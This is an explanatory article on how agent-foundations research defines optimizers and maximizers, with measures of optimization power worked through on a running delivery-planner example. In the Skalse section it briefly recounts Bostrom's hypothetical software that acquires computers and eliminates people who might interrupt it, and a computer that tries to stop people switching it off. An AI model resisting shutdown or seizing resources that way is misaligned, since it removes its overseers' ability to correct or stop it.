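# What counts as an optimizer or a maximizer: definitions, imperfect search and proxies

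## The basic terms, and four planners to compare

An optimizer, loosely, is a system that pushes outcomes towards ones that rank higher by some standard. A maximizer is an agent that takes the option with the highest value, or the highest expected value, of all those available to it. Both words are common in agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that studies goals and choice in the abstract. "Maximizer" has a fairly exact meaning there, but *Defining optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, reports that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system and that people tend to feel they know one when they see it. Dovetail's *Optimization* summarizes optimization as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states of the world. This covers a ball rolling into a valley as well as an agent trying to get somewhere.

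The loose meaning of "optimizer" matters because people draw conclusions from the label. Dovetail wants a definition because it believes the danger of powerful AI systems lies in their ability to strongly optimize their surroundings. Anyone who predicts a system's behaviour from the premise that it is an optimizer needs to know which systems count as optimizers.

### Options, objectives and the best option

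The underlying mathematics is older and not in dispute. An optimization problem consists of a set of options, an objective that assigns a number to each option, and the task of finding the option with the highest number (or the lowest, if lower is better). Mathematicians write the answer as "argmax", short for "argument of the maximum", which refers to the option itself rather than its number.

Google's guide to its route-planning software OR-Tools gives a small example. A salesperson must start at town A, visit B, C and D, and return to A by the shortest route. Of the six possible routes, none is shorter than A, C, D, B, A, which has a length of 90. The answer to the problem is the route, and 90 is the lowest value. Distances are the same in both directions, so the reverse route is equally short, and a problem can therefore have more than one best option. A problem can also have no best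 option. For example, no real number x makes 2x as large as possible. An option that is better than all its neighbours is called a local optimum, but it may not be the best overall. A hiker who walks uphill until every further step leads down has reached a local optimum, but may be standing on a foothill.

### Preference orderings, utilities and chances

An objective based on an agent's preferences can carry more or less information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines an agent's preference ordering as the ordering of options that arises from the agent's preference between any two of them. A customer who would rather have a parcel today than tomorrow, and tomorrow rather than never, has a preference ordering over three outcomes. The ordering doesn't specify how much worse "tomorrow" is than "today".

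A utility function adds that by assigning a number to each outcome, so that the differences between the numbers measure how much better one outcome is than another. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. One customer might rate the three outcomes 10, 8 and 0, while another might rate them 10, 4 and 0. Both rank the outcomes the same way, but the second customer minds the delay far more.

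The difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it. Suppose a courier offers a choice between certain delivery tomorrow and a coin toss between today and never. The coin toss has an expected utility of 5 for both customers. The first customer should refuse it, since tomorrow is worth 8, and the second should accept it, since tomorrow is worth only 4. Their shared ranking of the outcomes isn't enough to show that they should choose differently. So a definition of "maximizer" based on expected value needs a utility function, but a definition of "optimizer" based only on whether outcomes moved up a ranking doesn't.

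### Baselines and proxies

To say that a system pushed an outcome somewhere, we need to know what would have happened without the push. A baseline gives the probability that each outcome would have if no optimization took place. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky judges an outcome by how improbable anything at least as good would have been on such a baseline. But "no optimization" can mean several things. The forum post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) allows the baseline to describe what we expect if the agent does nothing or if it takes some default action, and these can give very different probabilities. For example, a green lawn at the end of a dry summer is improbable if nobody does anything, but unsurprising if the default is to leave the sprinkler on its timer.

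A proxy is a quantity that an agent pursues in place of the real goal because the two usually go together. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. Humans have one value function over states of the world, the trained agent has another, and the agent's function counts as a proxy if it is close enough to the human one by some set condition. The paper's simplest example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which give four possible states. Humans rate them 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train turns) and 0 (both turn and collide). The agent's function gives the first three states the same values but rates the collision 1.0. An agent that chooses the argmax of this function, the state it rates highest, therefore always causes the collision, whereas an agent that picks one of the four states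 at random causes it one time in four.

### How the two words slide

In mathematics, a maximizer is a point at which a function reaches its peak, rather than an agent. Cross and colleagues use the word this way when they describe an optimizer that puts all its probability on "one maximizer" of its target. Psychologists use it for a person who strives for the best choice, whether or not the search succeeds. In talk of AI goals, the word usually implies success. Dovetail's glossary entry *Ideal agent* names the utility maximizer as the most common model of an ideal agent, and it is easy to carry the ideal over to real machines. For example, a "paperclip maximizer", the field's stock example, is supposed to get as many paperclips as possible.

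"Optimizer" has a looser meaning in computer science. The database system PostgreSQL has a component by that name, and the manual page *Planner/Optimizer* describes its task as creating an optimal plan for executing a query. A query can be run in many ways that all give the same results. If the number of ways is manageable, the component examines each and selects the one it expects to run fastest. When a query joins very many tables, examining them all would take too much time and memory. Past a set threshold, the component therefore switches to a genetic search for a "reasonable (not necessarily optimal)" plan, though it is still called an optimizer.

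Route planning shows why this is normal. With ten towns to visit besides the starting point, the salesperson has 3,628,800 possible routes, and with twenty about 2.4 billion billion. Google warns that any routing software could take years to find the best answer to a large enough problem, and that OR-Tools therefore sometimes returns good solutions that aren't optimal. Programmers call a program an "optimizer" because of the kind of problem it works on, whereas calling an agent a "maximizer" describes the result it gets. Someone who calls a system an optimizer in the programmer's sense, and concludes from this that it will get the most possible out of the world, has confused the two meanings.

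Joar Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, points out another confusion, between solving a problem and changing the world. In the first sense, an optimizer is a system that runs an optimization algorithm, such as a linear-program solver (a linear program is an optimization problem with a straight-line objective and constraints). In the second sense, an optimizer is a system whose actions reliably push its environment in some direction, as a human's do. Skalse argues that either can occur without the other. A linear-program solver wired to the controls of a simulated world would not push that world in any particular direction, unless the wiring was cleverly chosen. A simple reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards and stores what it has learnt in a lookup table, comes to steer its environment without running an optimization algorithm inside. This second example is less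 clear-cut, because such agents commonly act by picking the largest number in a row of the table, which is a very small search.

Skalse criticizes a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines software that manages its own search for solutions in increasingly sophisticated ways, until it finds a plan that starts with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who might interrupt it. Skalse argues that the passage moves without explanation from a powerful solver to a system that tries to change its surroundings. Some commenters replied that every solver runs on a physical machine and so affects its surroundings. Skalse had already addressed this by comparing two computers. One solves very large linear programs very fast, and the other solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from switching it off. The two are plainly different, and the harmless one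 may be the better solver. The comparison distinguishes the two senses but leaves open whether a system of the first sort can become one of the second. Skalse agreed with a commenter who suggested that a training procedure acting from outside the system could cause that change.

Cross and colleagues give a formal definition that connects optimizers with maximizers. They define an Optimizer as a rule that takes a target function, a starting distribution over states and a number k for optimizing power, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged, and as k grows, the expected value of the target never falls. As k goes to infinity, the probability concentrates on states whose value is close to the highest possible, and the expected value approaches that maximum. (These last two conditions are equivalent when the target has an upper and a lower bound.) Their main example,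 the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the starting probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)), where g(x) is the state's value, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With two equally likely states worth 1 and 0, the better one gets a probability of about 73 per cent at k = 1 and 99.995 per cent at k = 10, but never reaches certainty. Under this definition, a maximizer that always picks the highest-value state is an extreme kind of optimizer, and most optimizers reach the maximum only in the limit. However, the definition describes how behaviour changes as k rises, so a single choice does not show whether an agent fits it.

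Agents that fall short of the best option have no standard names. We can call an agent a "best-attempt optimizer" if it aims at the best option but may miss it for lack of time, knowledge or skill, and a "mediocre optimizer" if it is designed or disposed to settle for less than the best it could find. People disagree about whether either kind of agent counts as an optimizer.

### Four delivery planners

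A delivery company has 1,024 possible plans for the day. Each plan has a true value, which accounts for everything the company cares about: punctuality, fuel, drivers' hours and damaged goods. Plan 1 has the highest true value and plan 1,024 the lowest. Four planners each choose one plan.

| Planner | How it chooses | Plan taken, by true value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Always takes the best plan | 1 |
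| B | Aims at the best plan and runs out of time | 16 |
| C | Takes the plan with the shortest total distance | 128 |
| D | Picks at random from the best 64 plans | Any from 1 to 64 |

Planner A behaves as a maximizer of true value. This description doesn't specify how A chooses a plan. A may compare all 1,024 plans every morning or follow a note left by somebody who once compared them all.

Planner B is a best-attempt optimizer. It has the same aim as a maximizer, and plan 16 was the best plan it had found when the vans had to leave. The database component is in the same position when it has too many tables to join.

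Planner C uses distance as a proxy for true value. Its plan is the shortest of all 1,024, so C is a perfect maximizer of shortness. By true value the plan ranks 128th, perhaps because the shortest route passes a school at a busy time. Whether C is a perfect optimizer or a poor one depends on which ranking we use to judge it.

Planner D is a mediocre optimizer. It identifies the best 64 plans and picks one at random, without trying to find the best among them. It picks plan 1 with probability 1/64, and the average rank of its picks is 32.5. D closely resembles a "quantilizer", a proposed design that draws at random from a top fraction of its options.

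The ranking alone does not settle whether B or D serves the company better, even though D looks worse by that average. The answer depends on the utility function, which specifies how much each plan is worth. If plan 1 is worth 1,000 and every other plan about 1, D's expected value is close to 17, while B always chooses plan 16, which is worth about 1. If value instead falls by the same amount from each plan to the next, B does better than D on average.

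### Where the views part

Suppose that one morning D happens to draw plan 16, the plan that B has just handed in. If optimizing is defined by results, B and D did equally well that morning, and Yudkowsky's measure, which converts a rank into a number of bits, gives them the same score. If it is defined by inner workings, the shared result doesn't show whether either planner optimized, and we have to find out whether each one searched through plans and compared them. Even planner A might then not count as an optimizer, despite its perfect record, because it is a note pinned to the wall and doesn't search.

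Another test is to close a bridge, so that the previous best plan becomes a bad one, and see which planners find the new best plan. *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) treats this kind of behaviour under disturbance as central to optimization. Whether a system is an optimizer may also depend partly on how we describe it. On this view, a system is an optimizer when treating it as one predicts its behaviour better than any simpler account would. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that always comes up heads, which we can predict without assuming that the coin wants heads.

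These tests can disagree about the same system, and others are in use. The wiki page *Comparison of terms related to agency* lists well over a dozen, along with cases to try them on, such as humans, natural selection, thermostats and plants.

It is also unclear whether being an optimizer is a yes-or-no matter or a matter of degree. A reply in the forum thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* calls the definition an open research question and offers a rough scale: a system is more optimizer-like the more successfully it converges on a target from any starting point and past any obstacle. Cross and colleagues include degree in their definition, as the number k. On views like these, B may be a weaker optimizer than A. A strict test of inner workings could instead count B, who searched and missed, as an optimizer and exclude A if A only reads the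 note.

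## The view that an optimizer is known by its results

If results are what make a system an optimizer, we need a number for how good a result is. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* builds one from a preference ordering over outcomes and a baseline. The optimization power of an outcome x, in bits, is

OP(x) = −log2 P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the probability on the baseline. Each extra bit halves the baseline chance of doing so well. Twenty bits correspond to a chance of about one in a million, as Yudkowsky notes in an earlier post of the same year, *Optimization*.

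*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes a searcher who draws options at random until one falls inside a target set. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the searcher needs 1/p draws on average, and the score in bits, −log2 p, is the base-2 logarithm of that number. A random searcher would need 64 draws, on average, to match or beat an outcome that scores 6 bits.

The score depends on what we rank. Yudkowsky imagines a switch whose position, which nobody knows, determines whether the world survives. Forcing it into the right position gains one bit. Physics requires that an equal amount of disorder go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat, but we have no preference about the photon, so it doesn't lower the score. A system with circular preferences has no ranking. In evolution, one variant of a gene can displace a second, which displaces a third, which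 displaces the first, and Yudkowsky says we can't interpret this cycle as optimization. A commenter cautioned that a prisoner who picks food, then water, then a book may have consistent preferences and simply be hungry first.

The simplest form of the measure counts possible outcomes and gives them all equal weight. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* showed why this doesn't always work. If the list contains one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a vast number in which they break, anything that doesn't break them appears to be an extremely strong optimizer. The post itself weights outcomes by their default probability, which removes the problem but makes the result depend on the choice of default.

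### Scores for the four planners

Suppose the baseline picks each of the 1,024 delivery plans with equal probability. Planner A takes plan 1, the best, which has a 1/1,024 chance of being picked, so A scores 10 bits. Planner B takes plan 16. The baseline has a 16/1,024, or 1/64, chance of picking a plan at least that good, so B scores 6 bits. Planner C scores 3 bits on true value, because a random pick would do at least as well one time in eight, but it scores the full 10 bits on distance, the quantity it pursues. Planner D scores at least 4 bits every day and averages about 5.4.

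A planner that picks at random from all 1,024 plans averages about 1.4 bits. The worst plan scores 0, the middle one 1 and the best 10, so the average has to be positive. Subtracting 1.4 from a planner's average gives the amount by which it beats chance, which is about 3.9 bits for D. Because scores can't be negative, the measure also barely registers sabotage. A planner that deliberately takes the worst plan every morning scores 0, only about 1.4 bits below chance.

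On this view B and D are still optimizers, but weaker ones than A. Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* is a Toyota Corolla. The Corolla isn't optimal, because some possible cars made from the same atoms would be faster, safer and cheaper to run. It is still optimized, because almost no other arrangement of those atoms is a car. If we want a yes-or-no answer to whether something is an optimizer, we have to add a threshold.

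The measure also doesn't require anyone to be trying. Planner A would still score 10 bits if it were only a note pinned to the wall, and a bottle cap that keeps water in can score well too. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) gives the example of two gases that start out separated in a container. If we rank states by how mixed the gases are, the gases move up the ranking on their own, and we can't attribute this to any part of the container.

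### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose a system reaches the second best of three equally likely outcomes. It scores log2(3/2), or about 0.58 bits, whether the outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 10 or 0, 1 and 10, although it gets 90% of the maximum value in the first case and only 10% in the second.

The problem is worse when results are uncertain, because a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to choose between gambles, as the courier's coin toss showed. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that we therefore can't use a ranking to determine which of two agents with uncertain results optimizes more. Averaging their bits treats bits as if they were utilities, and can give a worse action a higher score. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives the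 best or the worst outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of only 2 but scores an average of 0.79 bits.

The same problem arises with the planners. When plan 1 is worth far more than all the others, D is better for the company than B on average but has a lower average score.

Yudkowsky saw that judging a plan by the probabilities of its outcomes requires a utility function. He suggests counting how many of the possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen one. However, the scorer needs the right probabilities, and will underrate the choice of an agent that knows more than the scorer does. Yudkowsky says the scorer could detect such an agent because it would regularly get better outcomes than the scorer expected.

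Alex Altair, whose work on optimization both posts discuss, thinks the ranking is enough. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* he separates optimization, in which a state moves up an ordering, from agency, which involves choosing between actions with uncertain results. Only agency requires a utility function. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, adjusts the network in whichever direction lowers its error, without comparing actions with uncertain results. This is a reasonable defence of the measure as a description of what happened, but it is less helpful to the company, which has to choose between a steady planner and an erratic one before it knows what either will do.

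The ordering also doesn't specify when to measure the system. A system may let things get worse for a while so that they end up better, so its score depends on when it is measured. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* goes through several ways to fix the moment or combine many moments, and finds that each adds an arbitrary choice. Altair says that only the final state matters. If an agent cares about having seen something along the way, its memory of the event is part of that state.

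### Scoring with utilities

The obvious repair is to put utilities into the formula, but the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so the score shouldn't depend on either. If we measured optimization as the percentage gain in expected utility, a rise from 10 to 12 would score 20 per cent. Adding 90 to every utility would turn the same change into a rise from 100 to 102, which would score only 2 per cent.

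*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, by Matt MacDermott and his co-authors, tries to get round this by measuring every utility from the worst outcome. Yudkowsky's formula uses the share of baseline probability that lies on outcomes at least as good as x. The new formula uses the share of baseline expected utility, above the worst, that comes from those outcomes. In symbols, with w as the worst outcome,

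OP(x) = −log2 [ Σ p(y)·(u(y) − u(w)) over outcomes y at least as good as x, divided by the same sum over all y ].

Changing the unit or the zero point doesn't affect this score. Its designers had hoped that the second best of three outcomes would score more when it is nearly as good as the best, but it always scores 0 bits. The worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so the best and second best together always make up the whole amount.

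MacDermott and his co-authors reject the measure for another reason: it depends on the value of the worst outcome even if that outcome can't happen. They say that if we add an imaginary catastrophe with a hugely negative utility and a probability of zero, we can make the score as low as we like, because nearly all the baseline's utility then comes from avoiding the catastrophe. The formula doesn't quite support this. With outcomes worth 0, 9 and 10, the best scores 0.93 bits. After we add a catastrophe worth minus a million, it scores about 1.58 bits, which is what Yudkowsky's measure gives. Every real outcome is now about a million above the worst, so the differences between them hardly matter and only their probabilities count. The objection still holds, because inventing an impossible outcome changes the scores, and a terrible enough one removes the information about utility that the formula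 was meant to add.

A commenter suggested measuring from the status quo instead, so that someone who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 gets more credit than someone who started with $1,000,000. The reply was that the formula would then divide by zero, because the baseline's average gain over itself is zero.

### Utility as code length

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, also measures optimization in bits, but uses description length. He proposes that optimizing the world means changing it so that a chosen code describes it in fewer bits. An efficient code gives short descriptions to common things and long ones to rare things, as Morse code gives "e" a single dot and "q" four signals. If a model M assigns probability M(x) to a state x, the best code for that model uses −log2 M(x) bits to describe x. A builder's code would have short descriptions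 for worlds with a finished house and long ones for worlds with a pile of lumber, so building the house shortens the description.

The link with expected utility takes three steps, for a world with finitely many states.

1. Given a utility function u, let M(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u over all states. The division makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. The code length of x is then −log2 M(x) = log2 Z − u(x).
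3. Averaged over the states that an action may lead to, the code length is log2 Z minus the action's expected utility. No action changes Z, so the action with the shortest expected description is the action with the highest expected utility.

The argument also works in reverse, since any model M gives a utility function, u(x) = log2 M(x). For example, a parcel might arrive on time, late or never, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The weights are then 4, 2 and 1, and the model's probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The code lengths are about 0.8, 1.8 and 2.8 bits, so each extra unit of utility shortens the code by exactly one bit.

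Wentworth uses the equivalence to split maximization into two parts. The expected code length equals the entropy of the world, which measures its unpredictability, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the world's distribution and the model's, which measures how much the two differ. Maximizing utility therefore means making the world more predictable and more like a particular model. If nothing can reduce the entropy, an optimizer can increase utility only by making the world more like the model.

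However, the equivalence is of limited use for measuring optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the extra "bits" one action has over another are just its extra units of utility. Multiplying the three utilities by ten increases the gap between a parcel on time and a late one from one bit to ten, although nobody's preferences have changed. Wentworth had already noted that every utility function corresponds to a family of models, one for each choice of unit.

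The same freedom exists in the Boltzmann optimizer that Cross and colleagues use, where doubling every value has the same effect as doubling the optimizing power k. Their simplest model avoids the ambiguity by fixing the scale in advance, with 0 as the worst outcome imaginable and 1 as the best. A commenter on the 2023 post thought that the scale might be determined by how real systems behave, because a system that chooses the better option with high probability, but not certainty, shows how large a difference it responds to, though nobody in the discussion could say how to find that scale.

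### Six requirements and a result

MacDermott and his co-authors then stated formally what they wanted from a utility-based measure. Let p be the baseline distribution over outcomes, q the distribution that an action produces, and u the utility function. The score OP(p, q, u) should satisfy six conditions:

1. Small changes in p, q or u make only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying u by a positive number leaves the score as it was.
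3. So does adding a constant to u.
4. The score is zero whenever q and p have the same expected utility.
5. Of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility gets the higher score.
6. An action that picks between two others at random scores the average of their scores, weighted by the chance of each.

They added an informal seventh condition, that the measure should be interesting and not weird. We should learn something from it that we don't learn from expected utility, just as we learn something from Shannon's measure of information that we don't learn from probabilities alone.

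The six formal conditions are consistent, but only one family of measures meets them. The sixth condition makes the score of an action an average of scores for single outcomes. The fifth requires those outcome scores to rank all actions, including random mixtures, exactly as u does. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, on which expected utility theory rests, then implies that the outcome scores are u with a different unit and zero, so the measure is expected utility on a new scale. The fourth condition sets the zero at the baseline's expected utility. People who call this result an impossibility often mean that the six formal conditions conflict with the seventh. The argument for that conflict is not conclusive, because the unit may depend on p and u in some subtle, illuminating way. MacDermott and his co-authors take the result as moderately strong evidence against finding such a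 measure.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed one member of this family that is still useful, a score linear in utility that is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the maximum. It meets all six conditions unless the baseline already achieves the maximum. The table gives this score as a percentage of the possible gain in two cases. In the first, value falls by equal steps from each plan to the next. In the second, plan 1 is worth 1,000 and all the others are worth about 1.

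| Planner | Bits | Share of possible gain, equal steps | Share of possible gain, one great plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 6 | 97% | −0.1% |
| C | 3 | 75% | −0.1% |
| D (average) | 5.4 | 94% | 1.5% |
| Random pick (average) | 1.4 | 0% | 0% |

The number of bits is the same in the last two columns, even though B gets nearly everything the company could want in the first of these. In the second, B does slightly worse than a random pick, which has a small chance of hitting plan 1.

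Yudkowsky's measure meets the second, third and sixth conditions and fails the others. It isn't continuous, because when the utility of a rival outcome rises to equal that of the one achieved, the rival starts to count as "at least as good" and the score drops abruptly. It also gives zero only to an action that is certain to produce the worst outcome.

Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in agent foundations, proposed dropping the sixth condition. His measure starts from disturbance, which is how far an action moves the world's probabilities from the baseline, regardless of what anyone wants. The disturbance from p to another distribution r is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p(x)·log2(p(x)/r(x)). The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would achieve at least as much expected utility as the action did, so a removal firm that carries every sofa round the block before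 delivering it gets no credit for the detour. If expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would undo the loss.

The score belongs to the whole distribution and can no longer be broken down into scores for single outcomes, as a case with two outcomes shows. If a good and a bad outcome are equally likely on the baseline, doing nothing scores 0, and an action that raises the chance of the good outcome to 90 per cent scores 0.74 bits. Tossing a coin to decide whether to act gives a 70 per cent chance of the good outcome and scores 0.13 bits, well below 0.37, the average of the two scores. Planner A also gets an infinite score, because under this formula no finite disturbance turns an uncertain baseline into a certainty of the best plan.

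Readers questioned the conditions. One said that robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it is harder than finding a menial job but pays less, and asked why it should count as less optimization. The reply was that we may want to count only useful optimization. Someone who wants to measure difficulty will reject the fourth and fifth conditions, and the result does not apply to a measure that drops them.

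### Whose baseline?

Every measure so far, including Garrabrant's, compares the world with a baseline, and some critics think the baseline describes the observer rather than the system. Yudkowsky acknowledged part of this. A solution that seems obvious to a person will not seem improbable, so it will not look like much of an achievement, even if a chimpanzee or a snail could never find it. The chess computer Deep Blue can count as one large achievement by its programmers or as a new achievement in every game, depending on what we take as given.

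Garrett Baker argued in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that if optimization means producing improbable results, then learning how an agent works should make its results less improbable and so less optimized. An engineer who writes an optimization program and knows where it will end up would have to conclude that the program isn't an optimizer. Altair replied that the baseline is what the observer would expect if there were no optimizer, not what the observer actually believes, and that knowing the program doesn't change this baseline.

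The same thread illustrates the reply with a robot built to tidy a room. Its builder is sure that without the robot the chance of a tidy room would be 1 in 2,048. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits, even if the builder knows every line of its code. The score would be higher if the builder were more confident that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot. For those who object to counterfactuals, the thread suggests preparing the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and recording what happens.

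This answers Baker's original complaint, but we still have to choose what replaces the robot, which might be nothing, a robot that moves at random, or last year's model. The delivery company faces the same choice. Suppose that without a planner, the dispatcher would use plan 10 half the time and otherwise pick at random. The baseline chance of doing at least as well as plan 16 is now just over one half, so B's score falls from 6 bits to just under 1. A's score rises from 10 to 11, because the dispatcher now picks plan 1 only half as often. Both baselines describe a company without a planner, and both sets of scores are correct.

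It can also be hard to imagine a situation without its optimizer. Suppose a friend drives us to an airport through a city we don't know. We can't predict the turns, but we expect to arrive. If the friend turned at random at every junction, arriving would be very unlikely. To construct this baseline, we have to ignore the friend's destination but keep the streets, the car and the friend's hands on the wheel. We can only do that if we already know which part of the scene is the optimizer, so we can use the measure to judge how much a known optimizer achieves, but it is a poor tool for finding one.

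### Two buttons

Another commenter on the 2023 post imagined two buttons. One produces the possible world the agent ranks highest, and the other produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first scores far more bits. Getting a taco is also easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score seems to reflect the agent's surroundings as much as the agent.

This objection again depends partly on the baseline. If nobody presses anything in the baseline, the best world is astronomically improbable and the gap in scores is enormous. If someone presses a button at random, the best world has a probability of one half and scores 1 bit, while the taco scores 0. Under the second baseline, the buttons count as part of the surroundings and the agent gets credit only for choosing between them. The scores are then much closer, though an objector could fairly say that the whole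 problem is now choosing the right baseline.

People still disagree about the purpose of the measure. Someone asking how much a system changes the world will want the large number, since a badly placed button is dangerous however easy it is to press, but someone asking how capable the agent is will not. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* observed that wealth and power also let people reach improbable goals, and Yudkowsky answered that he didn't equate intelligence with a raw number of bits in some arbitrary domain. Similarly, if we give two copies of an agent different goals, one easy and one impossible, the copy with the easy goal will probably score higher, although both work in the same way.

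*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) builds this distinction into its definition of power. It studies a person who acts on messages from an advisory system, or oracle. It requires a measure of power to track "steering, not luck", meaning the ability to change outcomes rather than how valuable the available outcomes already are. The oracle's power must be exactly zero when its messages have no effect. Yudkowsky's formula fails this test when applied to a single outcome, because a planner whose instructions the drivers never read still scores 10 bits on any day when they happen to take plan 1.

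### Rare results as evidence

Yudkowsky also claims that the measure can be used directly in Bayesian reasoning, which updates beliefs by how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence. On his view, a highly optimized result is strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter replied that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values, which give the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Evidence for an optimizer depends on how much more probable the actual result is if there is one than if there isn't. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do at least as well only once in 1,024 times.

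Plan 16 illustrates the difference. It scores 6 bits because a random picker does at least that well one time in 64. But a random picker chooses plan 16 itself with probability 1/1,024, while D chooses it with probability 1/64, so seeing plan 16 favours D over a random picker by 16 to 1. It also rules out A, which always picks plan 1.

The commenter accepted that the shortcut works if an optimizer is equally likely to achieve any number of bits, and asked for that assumption to be stated. If the objection is right, the number of bits still measures how high a result ranks, but we can't infer from it alone how likely it is that an optimizer produced the result. Yudkowsky's own test for when to posit a mind also requires more than a high number of bits.

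### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals still use a baseline but compare different quantities. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) defines a living system's search efficiency as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the resources a random walk would use and those the organism uses. If a random walk would take a million steps to solve a problem that a cell solves in a thousand, the cell scores 3. Yudkowsky's measure, in bits, would give the cell the same score however long it took to reach the same solution.

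Chattopadhyay's *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) replaces the ranking with a yes-or-no test of validity. We choose a set of outcomes that are valid, for instance physically possible or grammatically correct, and that would rarely occur if the system did nothing. If the set has probability δ when the system does nothing and probability P when it acts, the "rare-valid lift" is (P − δ)/δ. A gas left to itself has a lift of zero by construction. If the valid set is the best 16 delivery plans, δ is 1/64. B always lands in the set and has a lift of 63. D lands in it a quarter of the time and has a lift of 15. The random picker now gets 0, and C, which never lands in the set, gets −1. However, A and B tie, because both always land in the set and the measure ignores differences within it.

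For a system that always succeeds, log2(lift + 1) equals Yudkowsky's bits for reaching that set, and lift depends just as much on the baseline. Chattopadhyay acknowledges that a poor baseline can inflate or depress the score. For written text, his baseline is a random draw from about 5 × 10^21 interpretable sentences. He assumes that 10 million of them are of exemplary quality and that an expert human writer always produces one of these, which gives the writer a lift of about 5 × 10^14. Assuming a million or a hundred million exemplary sentences instead would change the lift tenfold in either direction. The figure for OpenAI's model GPT-5 is one-eighth of the human one, entirely because the predictability of the two bodies of text differs by 0.03 bits per character. Nobody judged the quality of the sentences, so the comparison is weak evidence about how good either body of text is.

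Other papers treat optimization as a setting that we can adjust before the agent acts. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a parameter called optimization pressure controls how far an agent's choice of policy (its rule for how to act) can depart from a uniform random choice. The number k in the definition by Cross and colleagues has a similar role, with their starting distribution as the baseline. Zero has a clear meaning for such a setting, but not for Yudkowsky's bits. However, the setting describes a family of possible agents, and we can't infer it from a single plan.

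McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, addresses the ranking instead of the baseline. An established measure by Legg and Hutter scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight, but someone has to supply the rewards from outside. McCane's "intervention complexity" is meant to derive them from the environment, though someone still has to choose a resource function, which encodes a bias towards some solutions over others.

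## The view that an optimizer must search internally

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan offered two counterexamples to the idea that good results make something an optimizer. The first, which came from a conversation with Abram Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. Without the cap, the water would probably spill or evaporate. If an open bottle has a 1 in 1,024 chance of still being full after a week in a rucksack, the cap scores 10 bits, the same as planner A. But the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in.

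The second example is Filan's liver. Without it he would die and stop earning, so his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. Still, it seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes his bank balance.

The cap and the liver both count against any definition on which a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system were absent or acted randomly. Yudkowsky's measure becomes such a definition if we treat a high score as enough to make something an optimizer. The cap isn't a counterexample to his fuller view, on which we should call something an optimizer only if no simpler account predicts its behavior as well, because we can predict everything a cap does from its shape and stiffness. Filan conceded this,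 though he thought a system with complicated flaws, all predictable from its source code, should still be able to count as an optimizer. The liver is a stronger case against the fuller view because it has no such short physical description. Neither example shows that the bits are wrong as a measure of impact, since the cap makes a large difference to the water and the liver to the bank balance.

One commenter suggested repairing the definition by counting evolution and human designers as optimizers, and caps and livers as merely downstream from them. Filan answered that the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. Another commenter required a sensor, at least two possible behaviours and a link between them that tends to raise the objective. This excludes the cap. It also excludes the liver as an optimizer of bank balances, which it cannot sense,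 although it does sense blood. It might still include a bubble in boiling water, if we say that the bubble could have moved another way. Flint's later answer to the bottle cap example relies on how a system copes with disturbance. Filan wanted a definition that people could check against a program's source code before running the program.

### Optimized things and optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known definition of this kind. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans, policies or similar options for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs and can't be determined from its behaviour alone.

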